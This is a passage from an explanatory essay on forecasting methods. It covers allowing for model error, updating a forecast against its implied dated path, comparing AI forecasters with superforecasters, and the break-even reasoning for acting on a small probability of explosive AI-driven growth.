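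All three methods could share a mistake. If there is a one-in-ten chance that they do, and the claim's probability would then be 20 percent, the combined estimate is 0.9 × 3.4 + 0.1 × 20, or about 5 percent. Allowing for model error can also lower an estimate, as Davidson's allowance for impossibility does.

A forecaster can decide how much to widen a range for a quantity by checking how often earlier ranges made in the same way contained the outcome. If the forecaster's 80 percent ranges contained only 60 percent of outcomes, and the errors follow a normal distribution, each range should be about 1.5 times as wide.

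### Updating against a dated path

Forecasters can correct a forecast early if it implies what should happen along the way. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would rise from about 5 hours to 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 percent range of 15 to 40 hours. That implies a doubling every five months and a horizon of 12 hours in late July. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours less than two months after the forecast. The estimate was too uncertain to prove the forecast path wrong, but Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative. November's estimate of about 40 hours supports that conclusion.

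The test claim can also have a year-by-year path. If growth is about 3 percent in 2026 and rises by the same factor each year to reach 10 percent in 2030, it would be 4.1 percent in 2027, 5.5 percent in 2028 and 7.4 percent in 2029. Musk's forecast of 4 percent for 2027 is slightly below this path. Suppose the chance of at least 4 percent growth in 2027 is 70 percent if the claim will come true and 15 percent if it won't. If the claim's probability starts at 5 percent, growth of at least 4 percent in 2027 would raise it to about 20 percent, and slower growth would lower it to about 2 percent.

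Assessors should choose how to measure a forecast's accuracy before they see the results. By the AI Futures Project's averages, events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, but Naam calculates that the scenario implied time horizons more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. Someone who chose between these measures after seeing the results could justify moving the forecast in either direction.

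### What AI forecasters add

AI systems can now do some of this work. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, runs searches, breaks questions into smaller ones and combines the answers of several models. For the first time, an AI system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which require more judgement than questions about data series.

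The comparison has weaknesses, several of which the institute points out. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it relies on a statistical adjustment to compare people and machines that answered different questions. The intervals overlap too much to show that any system is better than the superforecasters. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, written before the July result, superforecasters also object that many questions favour fast access to data, and that if many systems are tested often, one will eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but both objections are sound.

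A direct contest gave a similar result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by a negligible 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so averaging helps only if most of the forecasts are good. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a tournament open to people. He had written a year before that they couldn't compete, though he now works with a company that makes them.

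For the test claim, the known weak points of AI forecasters matter more than their average score. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and a chain consists of conditional questions. The best AI forecasters, like human forecasters, also tend to underestimate AI progress. In the summer of 2026, both gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

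They are still useful for finding past cases and checking whether a set of answers is consistent, because they are cheap to run. Suppose a system puts the probability of the test claim at 2 percent, the probability that AI will do half of cognitive work at 30 percent, and the probability of the claim if that happens at 20 percent. The last two imply that the claim's probability is at least 6 percent, which is more than 2 percent, so at least one answer must be wrong.

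### When to act on a small probability

A 5 percent forecast means the event probably won't happen, but it can still justify preparing for it. Preparation is worthwhile if the probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a system for paying displaced workers quickly, and the system would prevent $50 billion of hardship if growth exploded. The break-even probability is 2 percent, so at 5 percent the government should build it.

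The same 5 percent probability is also a reason not to stake everything on the claim. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention people who have stopped saving because they expect AGI soon. There is a 95 percent chance that explosive growth won't have come by 2030 to make up for their missing savings. Even if it has, the gains may go mainly to people who own capital, and those who stopped saving will have less of it.

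Near the break-even point, a modest error in the probability can reverse the decision. The ten-step chain gave 0.4 percent, and halving the doubts raised that to 12 percent. If these were estimates for the growth that the payment system insures against, the first would rule the system out and the second would clearly justify it. The $50 billion needs the same scrutiny, because a large enough imagined loss can make any precaution look worthwhile, even one that wouldn't work.
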